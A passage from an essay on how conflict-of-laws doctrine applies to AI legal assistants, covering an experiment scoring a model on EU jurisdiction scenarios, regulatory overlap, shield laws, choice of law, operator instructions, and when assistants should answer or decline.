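Ma, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested part of this task in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, as one of several trials of a method for checking AI output. Two graduate students in private international law wrote 60 imaginary scenarios based on the EU's rules about which courts can hear civil cases and trade mark disputes. They judged the reference answers independently, then discussed their disagreements. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna at a low reasoning setting, had to fill in a structured record with its conclusion, the ground for the court's competence, the legal provisions behind it and whether the conclusion was conditional.

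The model answered each scenario three times under each of four conditions, for 180 records per condition and 720 in all. A record counted as a success if it followed the required format and consistency rules and matched the reference answer on the conclusion, the main ground of competence and the conditional label. It also had to cite at least one of the provisions the reference answer required.

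| Condition | What it added | Successful records |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | The facts and the output requirements | 73 (40.6%) |
| Retrieval | Up to 12 relevant provisions, in paraphrase | 96 (53.3%) |
| Fixed structure | Software that enforced the format | 101 (56.1%) |
| Full checks | An automatic audit, one chance to revise, and withholding of records that still failed | 143 (79.4%) |

Supplying the provisions helped, but enforcing the format made no clear difference (the 95% interval for the gain was −3.3 to 9.4 percentage points). The largest gain came from the audit, which checked each record for internal contradictions, such as a conclusion that didn't fit the stated ground of competence, without access to the reference answers. Of the 62 records the model revised, 40 went from not matching the reference answer to matching it, and 3 went the other way.

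The figures don't measure how often the model named the wrong court. In one scenario, two people in Italy had agreed that Swedish courts would hear their disputes, but one of them sued in Italy anyway. The model correctly concluded that the Italian court should decline the case, but recorded the wrong ground. The revision corrected only the ground, so the record changed from failure to success even though a user would have received the same advice. The audit may also help less on new cases, because Ma and colleagues developed the collection of provisions and the search tool on the same 60 scenarios.

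Experts also reviewed three answers from two scenarios and found that the automatic scoring could wrongly pass or wrongly fail an answer. In one scenario, a French consumer had bought furniture online from a Dutch trader and separately confirmed a clause choosing the courts of Amsterdam. The model's answer was that the Amsterdam courts had jurisdiction because the trader was based in the Netherlands. This passed the automatic scoring, but the experts rejected it because a defendant's home gives jurisdiction to the courts of a country, not to those of a particular city, and because the consumer's confirmation didn't automatically make the clause valid.

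In the other scenario, the defendant lived only in China and the EU rules left the question of jurisdiction to German national law. The model's explanation was acceptable, but it failed the scoring because it labelled its conclusion conditional. It was certain that German law would decide the question, even though it was still open whether that law would let the court hear the case. An assistant should distinguish these two points when it tells a user where to sue.

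### Where the comparison with a court fails

The most serious objection to borrowing from conflict of laws is that an assistant isn't a court. It binds nobody, usually hears only one side, can give more than one answer, and may repeat the same answer to millions of people. Each difference undermines some of the field's lessons but not others.

Courts can take people's property, so they need limits on their competence and reasons to defer to other states. An assistant has no such power and owes foreign states no courtesy, but it still has to know the rules that these concerns lead courts to follow. It should apply English choice-of-law rules to the flat in Nice only because a French court would.

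Hearing only one side is a bigger problem. A court can test the fact that determines the applicable law, while an assistant gets it from someone with an interest in the result. The daughter will stress her mother's months in Nice, and the friend will stress the plan to return to Bristol. Under the Succession Regulation, an authority has to assess the person's life as a whole, including how long and how regularly they stayed in a country and why. Someone who works abroad for years may still have their habitual residence at home if their family and social life remain there. The list of facts to ask for stays the same, but any answer that depends on a disputed fact should be conditional on it.

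An assistant can give several answers, so it has much less need for the methods courts use to choose between conflicting laws. Currie's preference for forum law and Baxter's comparison of impairments exist because a judge must apply one law or the other. An assistant can say what courts in New York and Ontario would each do. Sometimes it can also suggest a course that is safe under both laws, which a judge deciding a past event can't do. For example, a person injured in Pennsylvania who sues within two years meets both Pennsylvania's deadline and Mississippi's longer one, so they don't need to know which applies. But a list of possible results doesn't help much if someone has to decide where to file tomorrow, so the assistant should still say which forum is most likely.

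The case for stated rules is stronger because assistants advise so many people. A judge who misreads a connecting factor affects the parties and perhaps some later cases, and a higher court can correct the mistake. An assistant may repeat the same mistake in thousands of conversations without anyone comparing them. Its advice could also change where people sue. The majority in *Ferens* worried that states might adopt long time limits to attract cases from elsewhere, and an assistant that told every late claimant about such a state would give states more reason to do so. It should still tell them, since the choice is lawful and a good lawyer would mention it. But developers should check which forums their assistants recommend across many users, because a pattern wouldn't be visible in any single conversation.

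## Regulatory questions, where several laws can apply at once

When a question is about regulation, an assistant looking for the authority likely to decide it may find several, each applying its own law. Courts don't use choice-of-law rules to choose among those laws. Dodge (2008), in *The Public-Private Distinction in the Conflict of Laws*, compares injury claims with competition claims. When an Illinois resident sued over an injury in Mexico, an American judge consulted Illinois's choice-of-law rules and decided the case under Mexican law. If the claim had been about a price-fixing cartel, the judge would have asked only whether the American competition statute covered it. If it didn't, he would have dismissed the claim, even if the cartel had clearly broken Mexican law.

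In private law a court asks which law applies, but in regulation it asks whether its own law applies. Courts in two countries can each find that their own law applies, so a user may have to comply with both laws.

### How far a statute reaches

A statute's reach can change greatly without any change in its wording. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade between the states or with other countries. In 1909 Justice Holmes held that it didn't cover what an American company had done in Central America, because the law of the place where someone acts determines whether the act is lawful. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand held that it did cover agreements made abroad between foreign companies, if they were meant to affect American imports and did so. In 1976 a federal appeals court began weighing American interests against other countries'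 interests before applying the Act. Dodge shows that each approach drew on the choice-of-law theory of its day, including the place-of-the-wrong rule and later the Restatement (Second).

Hand's effects test is still used, and the European Union and China now use one in competition law too, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. Under such a test, a company can break the law of a country where it has no office and its staff have never been.

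For most other federal statutes, American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. This presumption against extraterritoriality took its modern form in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). In that case, Australians who had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange couldn't sue under American securities law, even though part of the alleged fraud took place in Florida.

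The U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) sets out a two-step test for whether a federal statutory provision applies to conduct abroad. The court first asks whether Congress clearly extended the provision to foreign conduct. If not, it identifies the provision's "focus" and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from a former distributor and related foreign companies that used its trade marks around the world. The Court set the judgment aside because the trade mark provisions cover only use in commerce within the United States.

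Different parts of one statute can also differ in geographic reach. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court held that the federal racketeering statute covers some crimes committed abroad, but that private claimants can sue only over injuries suffered in the United States. An assistant therefore has to check the provision the user is asking about.

Some statutes define their own reach. Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers organisations that process data in the course of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. It also covers organisations with no establishment there if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, paid or free, or monitor people's behaviour there. This depends on where those people are, not on their citizenship, so an American on holiday in Paris can have rights under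 the GDPR against a foreign company, while a French citizen living in Chicago often won't.

A website doesn't fall under the GDPR just because someone in the EU can open it. The regulation's introductory recitals list signs that a seller is aiming at the EU, such as letting customers order in a language or currency used there, or mentioning customers there. Using an EU language is weak evidence if people also speak it in the seller's country. To apply Article 3, an assistant has to ask where the user is, who the customers are, and where they are.

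### Courts rarely help foreign regulators

A state can claim authority over someone abroad but have little ability to enforce it. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), India tried to recover tax in England from a British-registered company that had traded in India, and the House of Lords refused to help. According to *The Penal and Revenue Rules, State Law, and Federal Preemption*, American courts also don't enforce other nations' penal or tax laws, or foreign judgments based on them.

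Hemler (2021), in *Improving Cross-Border Compliance by Applying Foreign Public Law in State-As-Party Cases*, explains that this "public law taboo" is narrower than its name suggests. An English court will consult another country's citizenship law to decide whether someone is a citizen there, and it may take account of an overriding mandatory rule of the place where the parties must perform a contract. But it will not enforce a foreign state's governmental rights, even indirectly. For example, an English court rejected a Danish liquidator's claim over money stripped from a company whose only creditor was the Danish tax authority.

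The usual justification for the refusal is that a state would otherwise be exercising its power on another state's territory. Hemler replies that a court applying foreign law acts on the authority of its own state, so it gives up no sovereignty. Dodge thinks the only good reason to refuse is concern about reciprocity, since a state that collects others' taxes wants them to collect its own. Treaties can secure reciprocity, and EU countries already help one another recover tax.

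Even without help from a foreign court, a regulator can stop goods at the border, seize local assets, withdraw a licence or arrest someone who visits. An assistant needs to find out what the user owns, sends or does in each country, because that determines what a regulator there can act against.

### Duties that add up and duties that overlap

Suppose a bookbinder in Basel sells notebooks through her own website, with prices in Swiss francs, euros and pounds. She delivers to Germany and England. She asks an assistant, "What rules do I have to follow for my online shop?"

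If the assistant relies on her location, it will describe Swiss law. Swiss VAT doesn't apply to her exports, and Swiss law gives online shoppers no general right to withdraw from a purchase. Both statements are accurate, but if she acted on them, she would break the rules that protect her foreign customers.

Both Swiss data protection law and the GDPR apply to her. The GDPR applies because she offers goods in Germany, as her prices in euros and delivery there show. The German on her website proves little, because people in Basel also speak German. The United Kingdom kept the same test for offering goods in its own version of the GDPR, so that law applies too. The table compares a few of her duties, assuming each parcel contains one notebook, priced before tax at €50 for Germany or £40 for England.

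| Duty | Switzerland | Germany | England | How the duties combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on a sale | None on exports | 19%, or €9.50 | 20%, or £8 | They add up |
| Packaging | No registration for these exports | Register and pay towards recycling, however few parcels she sends | No registration at her size | They add up |
| Customer's right to cancel | None in general | 14 days from delivery | 14 days from delivery | The strictest satisfies all |
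| Reporting a serious data leak | As soon as possible | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | One deadline can satisfy all, but each authority needs its own report |

She has to deal with both German and English VAT, though never on the same parcel, and paying one doesn't settle what she owes on the other. In England she must register for VAT from her first sale, as must any foreign seller who sends consumers parcels worth £135 or less. For Germany she can pay through an EU import scheme, using an intermediary based in the EU, or leave the customer to pay on delivery. If she sold through an online marketplace instead, the marketplace would normally account for the VAT on these parcels in both countries. The assistant should therefore ask how she sells before it tells her to register anywhere.

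The rules on cancellation are easier to combine. If she gives every customer 14 days to cancel, she meets the rules in all three countries. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online shops to let customers cancel on their websites, and she can offer that to everyone too. She also has to tell customers about their right to cancel, because in Germany and England a customer who wasn't told can get up to 12 more months to do so.

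State and federal rules overlapped in a similar way in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963). California banned the sale of avocados with too little oil, including Florida ones that met a federal ripeness standard that didn't include oil content. Avocado growers argued that federal law displaced California's rule. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court ruled that federal law doesn't displace a state rule if people can comply with both and the state rule doesn't frustrate the federal one.

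The strictest rule isn't always obvious, because one country may have a longer deadline while another demands more information. A single event, such as the data leak, can also create both patterns. If the bookbinder reports the leak to all three authorities within a day, she meets every deadline, but if she reports it only to the Swiss authority, she leaves two duties undone.

A Swiss court is unlikely to help either foreign tax office collect the tax if she doesn't pay, but customs officers can hold her parcels. The assistant should say so without suggesting that she can ignore the tax. It should also tell her which legal obligations would end if she stopped delivering to a country. If she sells only two notebooks a year to England, she may well decide that registering for VAT there isn't worth it.

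### Commands that contradict each other

The usual American test for a contradiction between laws comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of conspiring to make some kinds of liability insurance, including pollution cover, unavailable in the United States. The reinsurers answered that Parliament had its own system for regulating them and that British law allowed what they had done.

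Five of the nine justices held that there was no conflict, because a person could "comply with the laws of both" countries. British law permitted the reinsurers' conduct but didn't require it, so they could have obeyed American law without breaking British law. Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, would have weighed the two countries' interests and dismissed the claims. He thought Britain had a heavy interest in regulating British companies in London, and the United States had only a slight one.

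*Throwback Thursday*, whose author worked on the case as a law clerk to a justice in the majority, argues that Scalia quoted selectively. One factor in his list mentioned both where the conduct took place and where its effects were felt, and he quoted only the part that favoured Britain. The majority's test is harder to manipulate, but it always favours a state that prohibits something over a state that allows it, however much the second state values the freedom.

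The test also leaves open how much someone must give up to comply with both laws. People can escape almost any contradiction by stopping the activity altogether. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), state law in effect required a drug maker to strengthen its warning label, while federal law forbade it to change the label. The Supreme Court treated this as a true contradiction, even though the company could have avoided it by no longer selling the drug.

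Legislatures sometimes avoid such conflicts by writing an exception into the statute. When Congress extended the ban on employment discrimination to American citizens working abroad for American-controlled companies, it exempted discrimination that the host country's law requires.

The EU's blocking statute instead bars people and companies in the EU from complying with the American laws listed in its annex, unless the European Commission gives them permission. The EU adopted the statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya that also restricted companies outside the United States, as *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains.

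*Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2021, shows how this can affect one company. Telekom supplied phone and internet connections to the German branch of an Iranian state bank, which had always paid on time. In November 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions that forbade anyone in the world to trade with the bank. Eleven days later Telekom, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled all its contracts with the bank. It did the same to at least four other companies with links to Iran. A German court ordered Telekom to keep the bank's connections running until the notice periods ended. Telekom then cancelled again, this time with notice but without giving a reason.

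The judges held that the blocking statute applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything, since the mere threat of sanctions can change how companies behave. Telekom didn't have to give a reason for cancelling. But if the evidence suggested that it was complying with the sanctions, it had to prove that it wasn't. If it couldn't, the cancellation would be void under German law, and Telekom could be fined up to €500,000.

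EU law allowed Telekom to stop trading with Iran, but not because of the American sanctions, so the same cancellation could be lawful or void depending on the reason for it. The judges limited this prohibition by requiring the German court to weigh the aims of the blocking statute against how likely Telekom was to lose American business and how much. The German court could also take into account that Telekom had apparently never asked the Commission for permission.

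A different set of laws would apply to a similar problem today, because the EU reimposed its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025.

### Abortion pills from New York to Texas

In December 2024 the attorney general of Texas sued Margaret Carpenter, a doctor in New Paltz, New York. He accused her of prescribing abortion pills by telemedicine to a woman near Dallas, which Texas law prohibits. She didn't respond, and in February 2025 a Texas judge ordered her to pay more than $100,000 in penalties and to stop prescribing abortion pills to Texans. With legal fees the debt came to $113,000. It grows at 7.5% a year, according to Truthout, or roughly $8,500.

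Texas first had to have its judgment accepted in New York before it could collect from the doctor's assets there, as Bannon of the Brennan Center for Justice explains. That meant filing it with a county clerk. In March 2025 Taylor Bruck, the acting clerk of Ulster County, refused to file it, according to the Texas Tribune's *NY county clerk refuses to file Texas’ fine for doctor* (2025). He relied on New York's shield law, which bars officials from using their offices to help other states act against reproductive care that is legal in New York.

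Texas asked again, Bruck refused again, and Texas sued him. New York judge David Gandin dismissed the case on 31 October 2025. He reasoned that the doctor's services were legal in New York and were the kind of activity the shield law was designed to protect, according to JURIST's *Judge dismisses Texas bid to enforce abortion judgment against New York doctor*. Texas appealed in May 2026, according to Hoodline's *Texas Appeals As Ulster Clerk Stands Firm In Abortion Judgment Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report.

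The dispute has since reached the US Supreme Court by another route. On 30 September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the Court for permission to sue New York, Massachusetts and California directly (*Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*). Texas isn't a party. The states seeking to sue want the Court to declare the shield laws unconstitutional and stop officials from enforcing them. Most relevant here, they argue that the US Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the others' judgments. They also argue that the shield laws violate the equal sovereignty of the states, create a public nuisance and interfere with interstate commerce. They cite an estimate that pills from other states account for about 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana. *Three states challenge New York abortion shield law at Supreme Court* (2026) reports that New York's governor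 and attorney general said the state would defend its law.

Under the *Hartford Fire* test, the doctor doesn't face contradictory commands, because New York allows her to treat patients in Texas but doesn't require it. She could comply with both states' laws by turning Texans away. The clerk's position is harder because New York law forbids him to file the judgment, while the Constitution may require New York to enforce it. If it does, the Constitution prevails. But in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court recognised that states needn't enforce one another's penal judgments, and a judgment for a penalty payable to the state of Texas may well count as penal.

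If the doctor asked an assistant whether she may prescribe to a patient in Texas, the assistant could begin with a list like this one. The last column is partly inference from the general rules.

| State | Its position | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The prescription is legal | Refuse to help other states punish her |
| Texas | The prescription is illegal, and a judgment fines her and bars her from repeating it | Collect from anything she owns in Texas, or ask a court in another state where she has assets |
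| Louisiana | It has a separate criminal case against her, according to The Nightly's *Texas abortion case rejected as New York clerk refuses to file judgment* | Arrest her if she goes there, or ask another state to hand her over |

Federal rules on dispensing the pills apply in all three states, so the assistant would need to check those too. It should also date its answer, because the law can change. A reply written in early 2025 would have mentioned the Texas judgment but not New York's refusal to file it, and the Supreme Court could change the legal position again.

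The answer would be different for a patient in Houston who asks whether she can order the pills. "It's legal in New York" would be badly misleading on its own. She also needs to know more than "it's illegal in Texas", because Texas's abortion ban penalises those who provide an abortion and exempts the pregnant woman herself.

### Listing the laws that apply

When several laws apply at once, an assistant should list every legal regime that applies to the user and say who can enforce it. This is an inference from how courts and regulators behave, because no source says it about assistants. For each regime, the user needs to know which fact makes it apply, what they have to do, and what the authority could do if they don't. The company that provides the assistant has its own regulators, but its duties don't belong on the user's list.

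Effects tests and laws like the GDPR let many countries claim authority over a business with a website, so a list of every country whose law might apply could be too long for the user to read. The assistant can keep the list short by including only countries where the user lives, works, owns something or deliberately seeks customers. A country that meets one of these criteria should stay on the list even if enforcement there is unlikely.

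Telling users to follow the strictest law is good advice on cancellation periods, where giving Swiss customers an extra right is only a small burden on the bookbinder. But to follow that advice, the doctor would have to stop treating Texans, and Texas law would then determine what a New York doctor does in New York. The assistant can tell her that stopping would comply with both states' laws, but it should also tell her what she would give up, and leave the choice to her.

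When two laws actually contradict each other, the assistant should look for an official way to resolve the conflict before the user acts. Telekom could have asked the Commission for permission to comply with the American sanctions, and the Court of Justice counted its apparent failure to do so against it. An assistant that described only the American sanctions, or only the blocking statute, would have had no reason to mention the option of asking for permission.

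## The user's choice of law and its limits

A regulator's rules bind people whether or not they agree to them, but the parties to a contract can usually choose the law that governs it. A Korean shipyard and a Greek shipping company may agree on English law even if neither has any connection with England. Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), the Rome I regulation from the earlier examples, requires courts to respect such a choice. The parties can choose a law for all or part of the contract, and they can change their choice later.

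A user may tell an AI assistant to "answer under Swiss law" because her contract mentions Swiss law, and a company may give the same instruction to the assistant on its website. These instructions resemble a choice of law in a contract, but they usually determine only which law the answer describes.

### Why parties may choose

The Hague Conference's *Principles on Choice of Law in International Commercial Contracts* (2015), non-binding model rules from an intergovernmental organisation, give the usual reasons for letting parties choose the law that governs their contract. If the parties choose no law, the applicable law depends on which court hears the dispute, because countries disagree on what the default should be. Parties who choose a law know their obligations from the start, and they can pick a neutral law or one that suits their kind of business. Most countries now accept this freedom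 to choose.

The Principles don't require any link between the contract and the chosen law. They even let parties choose a set of rules that no state has enacted, which courts have traditionally not allowed. But they cover only contracts in which each side acts in its trade or profession. They exclude consumers and employees, who are presumed to have less bargaining power.

*The Hague Principles on Choice of Law for International Contracts* questions whether the parties to a contract have equal bargaining power just because the contract is commercial. A café owner who signs a coffee company's standard terms is acting in her trade, but she probably can't negotiate the clause on applicable law any more than her customers could.

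A contract can send disputes to the courts of Zurich and still name English law as the governing law, so an assistant reading one for a user should look for both a jurisdiction clause and a choice-of-law clause.

### Limits on the choice

Rome I limits the choice of law in purely domestic cases. Under Article 3(3), if everything else about the situation is located in one country, the parties can choose a foreign law, but the domestic rules that people can't contract out of still apply. For example, two Milan firms with an entirely Italian deal can choose English law, but Italy's compulsory rules still bind them.

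English courts have read this limit narrowly, so a fairly slight foreign element can be enough to keep Article 3(3) from applying. In *Dexia Crediop v Comune di Prato* (2017), an Italian town had bought interest-rate swaps from an Italian bank under English law, and later tried to rely on protective Italian rules. The Court of Appeal held that the situation wasn't purely Italian, partly because the parties had used a standard form meant for international deals and the bank had made matching deals with banks abroad.

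Consumers and employees get stronger protection. Under Articles 6 and 8, the choice of law is valid, but it can't deprive them of protections that the parties can't exclude by agreement under the law that would otherwise apply. In *Gruber Logistics* (2021), lorry drivers whose contracts referred to Romanian law said they habitually worked in Italy and claimed Italian minimum pay. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that minimum wage rules can, in principle, count as such protections.

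Overriding mandatory rules apply whatever law governs the contract. Article 9 of Rome I defines them as rules that a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests, such as its political, social or economic organisation. They are a narrower category than rules that people can't contract out of, but they can help businesses too. In *Ingmar* (2000), decided before Rome I, a British sales agent worked for a Californian company under a contract that named Californian law. The Court of Justice held that the agent could still claim the compensation that European law gives agents when their contracts end.

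A court always applies its own country's overriding rules. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties have to perform the contract, if they make performance unlawful. An older English case, *Ralli Bros* (1920), applied a similar idea to a contract under English law to ship jute from Calcutta to Barcelona. Spain had capped freight charges, so the court refused to order payment in Barcelona above the cap. The overriding rules of any other country don't apply as law. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), Greece wanted a German court to apply Greek pay cuts to a teacher at a Greek school in Nuremberg. The Court of Justice held that the German court couldn't apply them as overriding rules but could take them into account as facts if German law allowed.

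Finally, Article 21 allows a court to refuse to apply a foreign rule if doing so would be "manifestly incompatible" with the forum's public policy.

### An album from Basel

Suppose a woman in Freiburg, Germany, orders a ready-made photo album for €180 from the bookbinder in Basel. Under the website's terms, Swiss law governs the sale, but customers keep the protection of compulsory rules in their home country.

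Article 6 protects her only if the bookbinder does business in Germany or directs business there. Recital 24 of Rome I quotes an official declaration that a website's language and currency are irrelevant to this. In *Pammer* (2010), however, the Court of Justice accepted them as evidence when they differ from those normally used in the seller's country. The euro prices and the delivery to Germany, which already bring the bookbinder under the GDPR, should therefore be enough for Article 6 too.

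The table shows three problems the customer might have. They are alternatives, and the third assumes she ordered the album much earlier.

| Problem | Swiss law | German law | In a German court | In a Swiss court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She changes her mind ten days after delivery | No general right to cancel | 14 days to cancel | She can cancel | She can cancel |
| The spine splits and she complains five weeks later | Too late, because buyers must report a defect at once | In time | She keeps her claim | She keeps her claim |
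| She paid in February 2022, the album never came, and she sues in December 2026 | In time, because she has at least five years | Too late since the end of 2025 | She can claim under Swiss law | Too late |

A German court would apply Swiss law as the chosen law, but add the compulsory German protection where it's better for her, so she would win all three claims. A Swiss court would probably apply German law throughout, because Switzerland's own statute doesn't allow a choice of law in consumer contracts of this kind. The statute is meant to protect consumers, but here she would lose the third claim because the court would ignore the clause. She can choose the German court, since a treaty between Switzerland and the EU lets her sue at home.

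The wording of the clause also matters. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon* (2016), Amazon's terms for Austrian customers named Luxembourg law and didn't mention the protection Austrian law gave them. The Court of Justice held that such a term is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the named law applies. An assistant that reads the bookbinder's terms and replies "Swiss law applies, so you can't return it" would create the same false impression.

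### When the user names a law

The woman in Freiburg could ask, "What are the Swiss rules on returning things bought online?" She can choose any law for that question because she is asking about the law itself, and the assistant only has to describe Swiss law correctly.

But if she asks, "Can I send the album back? Use Swiss law," she wants to know what she may do. An accurate account of Swiss law alone would lead her to keep an album she could return. The assistant should explain that Swiss law gives her no general right to cancel, and then that German law gives her a right to cancel that the contract can't take away.

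The difference is easier to see where nobody can choose which law applies, as with speed limits. A driver on a motorway near Strasbourg asks an assistant how fast he may go and tells it to answer under German law. Germany has no general speed limit on motorways, but the French police can still fine him for exceeding 130 km/h, because his instruction only changed which country's law the assistant described.

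A choice of law in a contract works because both parties agreed to it and a court will enforce it within limits. A user's instruction to an assistant has neither the other side's agreement nor a court to enforce it. One test of whether the user's choice matters is whether the other person or authority involved would have to accept it. Two companies still drafting a contract can make English law apply by agreeing on it, so the assistant can compare English and Swiss law for them as real options. But a tenant can't make a Brooklyn landlord follow Californian deposit rules by asking an assistant about them. This test is an inference from the legal rules, and nobody seems to have tried it on users.

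A warning that another law may apply is worth including if the user plans to act on the answer, the other law binds them, and it gives a different result. The assistant shouldn't add one every time someone names a law. For example, a law student who asks about returning goods under Swiss law, but hasn't bought anything, doesn't need to be told that German law may apply. If the user's purpose is unclear, the assistant can answer under the named law and add one sentence saying when that law wouldn't apply.

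### When an operator names a law

An operator is an organisation that builds a service on a developer's AI model. (OpenAI calls its operators "developers".) Suppose a tenants' charity in Manchester instructs its assistant to "Answer under the law of England." The charity has a good reason, because its staff can only check answers about English law. A user then asks about a flat in Glasgow, where Scottish law applies.

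The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says models should follow an operator's instruction over a user's if the two conflict. So the user couldn't get the charity's assistant to advise on Scottish law just by asking. But the *Model Spec* also says models should respect the intent behind an instruction. The charity wants to help tenants and is unlikely to want one in Glasgow to rely on English rules. The assistant can follow the instruction by explaining that it covers only England and that Scottish law applies to the flat.

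OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), operators still direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the operator. The revision also adds guidance on using context to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

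A harder case arises when the operator gains from the choice of law. A haulage company might give its drivers an assistant for questions about pay and tell it to answer only under Romanian law, though the drivers work in Italy. If a driver asks whether he is getting the minimum he is owed and the assistant describes only Romanian law, the company gets in practice what Article 8 prevents it from getting by contract.

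OpenAI gives operators broad latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That argument is weak here, because drivers don't choose their employer's software. The operator can reasonably limit the assistant to Romanian law, but the assistant should state that limit and tell the driver that Italian rules may entitle him to more. Rome I doesn't regulate assistants' answers, so this recommendation is again an inference, but the same reason for protecting the driver applies.

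### Laws that a court would refuse to apply

Courts use the public policy exception sparingly. In *Loucks v. Standard Oil* (1918), the company's employees had negligently run over and killed a New York man in Massachusetts. Unlike New York law, Massachusetts law set the damages between $500 and $10,000 according to how badly the defendant had behaved. Judge Cardozo allowed the claim under Massachusetts law. He reasoned that a court should refuse to apply a foreign rule only if it violates some fundamental principle of justice or morality, not just because it differs from the forum's own rule.

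*Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002) met that standard. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq took ten of the Kuwaiti airline's aircraft to Iraq and issued a decree transferring the airline's property to Iraqi Airways. Iraqi law would normally have governed the ownership of aircraft located in Iraq. The House of Lords refused to recognise the decree because it was part of a gross breach of international law.

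Article 21 concerns the application of a rule, so it doesn't imply that an assistant should decline to discuss repugnant laws. If the House of Lords had applied the Iraqi decree, it would have helped Iraqi Airways keep stolen aircraft. Explaining the decree to a history student doesn't transfer property to anyone. The judges who invoked the exception also had to describe the decree in their published judgment before they could reject it.

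Omitting a repugnant law from an answer can also hurt the people it targets. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 makes sex between people of the same sex punishable by life imprisonment. No German court would help enforce it, but a gay man from Berlin planning a trip to Kampala needs to know about it more than almost anything else in Ugandan law.

An assistant used by hundreds of millions of people may lend some respectability to a law by describing it neutrally, but this is mostly a reason to choose words carefully. "Ugandan law punishes" attributes the judgment to Uganda, whereas "homosexual offences are serious crimes" sounds like the assistant's own view. The assistant can also mention that human rights bodies condemn the law.

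The exception is a better guide when an assistant acts than when it describes the law. Suppose a mining company asks an AI agent to sort job applications for a site in a country that bars women from underground work, and to reject every woman. The agent would be applying the ban to particular people, much as a court does, so its developer has a reason like a court's to refuse. The same model should still explain the ban to a woman who asks whether she can apply.

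### Accurate answers that help someone do harm

The likely harm of an answer is a better reason to refuse a question than the repugnance of the law. The traveller's question about Uganda is harmless. A man who asks how to report his neighbour under the same law wants help getting someone imprisoned, which is a reason to refuse even though the law there allows it.

A morally acceptable rule can be dangerous in the same way. Under a 1980 treaty, member countries generally have to return children whom a parent has wrongfully taken abroad. A mother who fears her former husband will take their son may ask which countries haven't joined, so that she can ask a court to forbid travel there. The former husband might ask for the same list to choose a destination. If he writes that he is leaving with the boy on Friday without her consent, the assistant should withhold the list, but it can explain how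 to ask a court for permission to move.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to shoplifting in the 2025 text. Its models should refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use that answer. OpenAI accepts this risk because it would be impractical to withhold everything that might be misused. The case for answering the question about the treaty is at least as strong, since the list of members is public.

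Legal systems disagree about how to treat people who try to get around a protective law. France didn't allow divorce in the 1870s, so the Princess of Bauffremont, who was separated from her French husband, became a citizen of the German duchy of Saxe-Altenburg and remarried as a divorced woman. In 1878 France's highest court refused to recognise the result because she had changed her nationality to evade French law. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in England to avoid Denmark's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner, though it was to trade only in Denmark. The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that Denmark couldn't refuse to register the company's branch for that reason.

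A user's wish to avoid a law isn't enough to justify a refusal. Moving to a country with lower taxes is lawful, and so is choosing a court with a longer deadline, as the plaintiffs in Ferens v. John Deere did by suing in Mississippi. The assistant should consider who would lose protection and whether the plan is lawful where it takes effect.

A full answer often shows the user that a plan to avoid a law won't work. If the haulage company asks which country's law to put in its contracts so that it needn't pay Italian minimum wages, the correct answer is that no choice of law will achieve this for drivers who habitually work in Italy. If the assistant refused to answer, the company could still believe that such a clause works. Listing countries with low minimum wages without explaining this limit would do more harm than refusing or answering in full.

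OpenAI's first draft of the *Model Spec* had a broader rule that the assistant should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* objected that the law, at least in the United States, doesn't require this. The rule also doesn't specify which jurisdiction's law the assistant should follow, though an activity is illegal only under some particular law. For example, the doctor in New York who prescribes pills to a patient in Texas does something that New York permits and Texas punishes.

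### The law that binds the provider

The company that supplies an answer may itself be subject to a different law from the one the answer describes. A firm in London can explain Swiss law to a user in Freiburg without becoming subject to Swiss law on returns, but it has to follow the rules on who may give legal advice, which vary widely.

In England anyone may charge for most kinds of legal advice, though immigration advice is an exception. Germany requires permission for legal services outside court. In 2021 its Federal Court of Justice held that software that assembles contracts from a customer's questionnaire answers isn't a legal service, because it works like a book of forms and doesn't examine an individual's case. An assistant that analyses the customer's dispute over the album is less like a book of forms, so the ruling may not protect it.

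The German statute applies to a legal service provided entirely from abroad only if the service is about German law. The London firm could therefore discuss the Swiss rules with the woman in Freiburg without German permission, but it might need permission to tell her about the German right to cancel, which is the part of the answer that helps her. A provider worried about this could limit its assistant to Swiss law, as long as the assistant tells her that German law may protect her and that she should check it elsewhere.

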